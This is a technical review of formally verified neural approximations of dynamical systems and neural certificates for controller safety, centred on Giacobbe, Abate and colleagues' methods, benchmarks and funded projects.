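Majumdar and colleagues had doubts about decision diagrams in high dimensions but did not measure any on their six benchmarks. Van der Velden (2020), in *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*, had already compared the memory needs of neural networks with those of conventional controllers in several storage formats, after alternately training the networks and verifying them on a finite abstraction. Decision diagrams compressed the ACAS Xu tables well, even though these have more dimensions than any of the EMSOFT systems. But the tables resemble a finished controller, with one answer per state, so this result is little evidence of how well diagrams compress transition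 relations. For deployment, a decision diagram that keeps one input per state is an obvious alternative to test against the EMSOFT network and its exception table.

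## What solver-checked certificates show: Giacobbe's own work

The networks in *Neural Abstractions* approximate a system's dynamics over a continuous region, so Abate and colleagues could not check them row by row the way Majumdar and colleagues checked their tables.

For a system $\dot{x} = f(x)$, a network $N$ is a neural abstraction with error bound $\epsilon$ on a region $X$ if

$$\|f(x) - N(x)\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

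Every trajectory of the system inside $X$ is then also a trajectory of

$$\dot{x} = N(x) + d, \qquad \|d\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is a disturbance that may change at every moment. The proof is short: setting $d = f(x) - N(x)$ turns the second system into the first, and this $d$ never exceeds $\epsilon$. The abstraction is therefore sound. If none of its trajectories reaches an unsafe state, none of the original system's do either.

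Take $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, and let $N(x) = |x| - \tfrac18$. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute this. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero, so $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The error is

$$x^2 - |x| + \tfrac18 = \left(|x| - \tfrac12\right)^2 - \tfrac18.$$

The square lies between 0 and ¼, so the error never exceeds ⅛ in either direction.

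If this system starts at 0, it stays there. The abstraction also allows it to drift left, at a speed of up to ¼ at first, but the drift slows as $x$ falls, so the abstraction proves that the system never drops below −¼. It cannot prove that the system never drops below −0.1, which is also true, but a network with a smaller error bound might make that proof possible.

### How training and proof alternate

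Abate and colleagues train the network on sample points, then check it with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be satisfied. The solver searches the region for a point where the error exceeds the bound. If no such point exists, the bound is proved. If the solver finds one, they add that point and others near it to the training data and resume training.

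In the example, a network trained only at −1, 0 and 1 might learn $|x|$, which equals $x^2$ at all three points. The solver, checking whether the error ever exceeds ⅛, could return $x = \tfrac12$, where the error is ¼. Training on this extra point would shift the network's output down towards $|x| - \tfrac18$.

ReLU neurons make the finished network easier to analyse. Each neuron is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off neurons applies in a region with flat sides, where the network is a linear formula plus a constant. In the example, the velocity is $-x - \tfrac18 + d$ to the left of zero and $x - \tfrac18 + d$ to the right. Existing software such as SpaceEx can compute which states such a piecewise linear model can reach. The number of regions is usually manageable. One network in the tests had 22 neurons, which allow about 4.2 million patterns, but it had only 32 regions.

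The 2022 method covers only systems without control inputs, so it does not synthesise controllers. An engineer who already had a fixed controller could build it into $f$ and check the combination.

### Tests from 2022 and 2023

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, on six safety problems with at most three state dimensions. The times they report for their method include training and proof.

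| | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 s | 215 s |
| Steam governor | 62 s | 219 s |
| Exponential | failed after 1,034 s | 308 s |
| Water tank | could not analyse | 49 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | could not analyse | 19 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | could not analyse | 59 s |

They describe the performance on ordinary models as comparable, but Flow* was 165 times faster on the jet engine and 3.5 times faster on the steam governor. Neural abstractions have the advantage in the last three rows, where the models are non-Lipschitz, meaning that the velocity can change infinitely steeply from one state to the next. The water tank, for example, follows $\dot{x} = 1.5 - \sqrt{x}$, and the slope of the square root is infinite at zero. Flow* relies on derivatives and fails on these models, whereas the neural method needs only the values of $f$.

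In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) compared ReLU networks with step-function networks, which give a constant velocity in each region, and smooth sigmoid networks, which give a single nonlinear law. On the second non-Lipschitz model, the average error bound was 1.97 for step functions, 0.12 for ReLU and 0.08 for sigmoids, and the whole procedure took 33, 86 and 368 seconds respectively. Running Flow* took most of the 368 seconds. It could analyse the sigmoid network but not the original model.

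The largest system in that study had six dimensions, but five of its six equations were linear and the other contained one square root. Even so, runs took seven minutes on average, and three did not finish within half an hour.

### A faster proof, and certified compression

The proof step was the main obstacle to larger systems, because the solver had to reason about a nonlinear $f$ and a network together. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this difficulty. Abate co-wrote it, but Giacobbe did not.

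Their program divides the region into boxes. In each box it replaces $f$ with a linear approximation and a proven bound on the error. For $x^2$ on an interval of half-width $h$ around $c$, the approximation is $2cx - c^2$ and the bound is $h^2$, so halving the interval divides the bound by four. A verifier for neural networks then only has to compare the network with a linear function. If the verifier reports a violation at some point, the program checks that point with the true $f$. If the violation is a false alarm, the box was too large, and the program splits it.

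On ten networks with three layers of 64 neurons, this method proved every bound, while dReal, the solver used in 2022, finished only two within an hour. For the water tank, the time fell from 459 seconds to 0.56 seconds. The largest system, a seven-dimensional spacecraft model, took 94.5 seconds on a desktop processor.

Mathiesen and colleagues also certified the compression of a network that had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. The smaller network had 66,947 parameters, 98.4 per cent fewer than the original's 4.2 million. Proving that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes, and the program processed 3.5 million boxes. The number of boxes depends on how sharply the two networks bend and is not known in advance, unlike the number of rows in a table.

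In another test, a network that predicted 50 steps of a trajectory had a mean squared error of 0.002, but the program found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded 0.1. The program still certified 99.03 per cent of the region, so an engineer would know where to trust the network.

These methods could also reduce the memory that controller synthesis needs. If a network took both the state and the control input and had a proved error bound, it would have the same form as the systems in the EMSOFT paper, with the error as part of the disturbance. A synthesis program could then compute transitions from the network on demand instead of storing them.

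### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

Giacobbe's own approach to guaranteed controllers uses certificates instead of a finite model. Abate describes a certificate as a function of the state whose properties prove that the system meets its specification. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like stored energy. If it falls along every trajectory and has its minimum at the resting point, the system must settle there. A neural certificate is a neural network used as such a function, and researchers usually train and check it in the same kind of loop as a neural abstraction.

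If the disturbances are random, the certificate $V$ only has to fall or stay level on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le V(x_t).$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10, because a higher chance would push the gambler's average money above £1.

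The same reasoning applies to safety. If $V$ is never negative, is at most $\alpha$ at the start, and is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most $\alpha/\beta$. This guarantee is probabilistic, unlike the worst-case guarantee in the EMSOFT paper.

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extends such certificates to a much wider class of requirements. In the basic form of these requirements, a system must either stop visiting a set $A$ or keep returning to a set $B$. The certificate $V$ must fall by a fixed amount on average in the part of $A$ outside $B$, may rise by a limited amount in $B$, and must not rise on average anywhere else. A system that kept visiting $A$ without returning to $B$ would eventually drive $V$ below zero, which the conditions forbid.

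One of their examples is $x_{t+1} = \kappa x_t + w_t$, where $x$ starts at 100 and $w_t$ is a random disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The task is to choose $\kappa$ so that $x$ settles between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the certificate $V = x + 1$ falls by at least 0.5 per step on average while $x$ is 1 or more. Since $V$ starts at 101, $x$ must drop below 1 within 202 steps on average, though it actually takes about seven. A certificate can therefore prove that something will happen while giving only a very loose bound on when. A separate condition, that $x$ never drops below −0.2, rules out the unsafe states.

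This method does synthesise controllers. A single solver query can look for the certificate, the set of states the system never leaves, and the controller's coefficients. The prototype solved all 11 benchmarks, six of which included a controller, in under 30 seconds each. For a heated room that must stay within 3 degrees of 295 kelvin, the controller is a linear formula for the heating, defined by two numbers, $-1/32$ and $4787/512$. But the room's state is a single temperature, and the researchers fixed the formula's form beforehand. The certificates are also linear formulas, not neural networks.

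### Guarantees in continuous time

Like grid-based controllers, a certificate for a step-by-step model gives no guarantee between steps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) replaces the condition on the next step with one on the average rate of change of $V$, including the effect of continuous random noise.

They certified controllers for two systems, each with two state dimensions: an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, and a controlled version of a random process common in finance. Both specifications required a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the target safely, and at least 0.9 of staying there afterwards. To allow for imprecision in the check, they trained the network towards a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 1/40, although 1/10 would be enough. Training needed an average of three checks for the pendulum, at about 15 seconds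 each, and eleven for the other system, at about 21 seconds each.

The staying guarantee does not hold for the pendulum as they define it. The noise in its angular velocity has constant strength, so with probability one it will eventually push the pendulum out of the target. The proof assumes that $V$ keeps falling on average after the pendulum arrives, but the certificate's conditions exempt an innermost part of the target from this requirement. The conditions limit the chance of escape each time the pendulum leaves that part, but not the chance of escape over all time. This does not affect the guarantee of reaching the target safely.

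Neustroev and colleagues certify an existing controller and leave for future work the synthesis of a controller together with its certificate. Their model also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. A microcontroller updates its output only at intervals, so its behaviour would need a further proof.

### Certificates and tables compared

Certificates take very little memory. Judging by the layer sizes, the pendulum's certificate has about 1,200 parameters. Its controller, the only part that has to go on the device, has about 4,400, which take about 18 kB at four bytes each. The EMSOFT controller network for a pendulum takes about 0.9 MB, not counting exceptions, although the model and the task are different. Certificates also don't require storing a transition relation during design.

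The difficulty shifts to checking the certificate. Neustroev and colleagues divide the state space into cells and bound $V$ and its average rate of change in each one. The pendulum check starts with 160,000 cells, 400 along each axis. The same spacing in five dimensions would give about 10 trillion, far more than the 30.7 million state-input pairs of the five-dimensional car. The program can discard each cell after checking it, so the limit is time rather than memory. Abate writes that certificates could mitigate the explosion in the number of states, but also that the field acutely needs methods that scale.

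Majumdar and colleagues can repair any wrong entry in their tables, but a certificate that violates one of its conditions at a single point is not yet a proof, and more training may not fix it. The solver also needs a mathematical model of the system, whereas the EMSOFT tables can come from recorded trajectories. Abate mentions recent work that drops the solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples. This would make certificates usable without equations, but the guarantee would be weaker.

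A grid search considers every available input in every cell and needs no initial idea of what the controller looks like. The certificate methods of 2024, by contrast, started from either a formula with unknown coefficients or a finished controller.

### Controllers in low-precision arithmetic

Giacobbe's 2020 work with Henzinger and Lechner on low-precision networks matters more for certificates than for tables, because a proof over a continuous region has to include the rounding, while for a finite table it is enough to rerun the check.

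Edoardo Manino, a lecturer at the University of Manchester, is working on this problem with the University of Birmingham and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes a "dead zone" near the target, where a quantised controller can no longer correct the system. For example, a chip that can output only whole numbers rounds a correction of 0.4 to zero, so the system may never settle. Manino proposes a Lyapunov certificate that must decrease everywhere except in a small zone around the target, with one proof covering both the rounded controller and the continuous physical system. Manino presents this as a goal and reports no results yet.

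### Giacobbe's position and current projects

Giacobbe (2025), in *Neural certificates*, argues that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one, so machine learning can find the certificate and symbolic reasoning can check it. The result is then sound no matter how unreliable the training is. Checking can still take longer than training, however. For the six-dimensional water tank that Edwards and colleagues tested, training took 102 seconds on average and the proof 323.

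Giacobbe writes on his website that he aims to guarantee that algorithmic systems are safe and trustworthy. Much of his recent funding comes from ARIA, which also supported the continuous-time work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The University of Birmingham lists him as principal investigator of two ARIA projects: Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic, scheduled from September 2024 to September 2026, and Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification, which runs until February 2027. According to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, he shares the hardware project with Manino, and it is one of a group of projects with budgets of up to £500,000.

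Giacobbe is also chief executive of Zeroth Research, according to his profile on the funding platform Manifund. This new non-profit in Birmingham is developing software to generate and check proof certificates for AI systems that control physical equipment. Its longer-term aim is for such systems to formally prove that they meet a safety specification with a stated probability. In Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, the team lists £1,168,007 in funding from ARIA. The team says its biggest challenge is the curse of dimensionality, which means that the problem rapidly becomes harder with each added variable.
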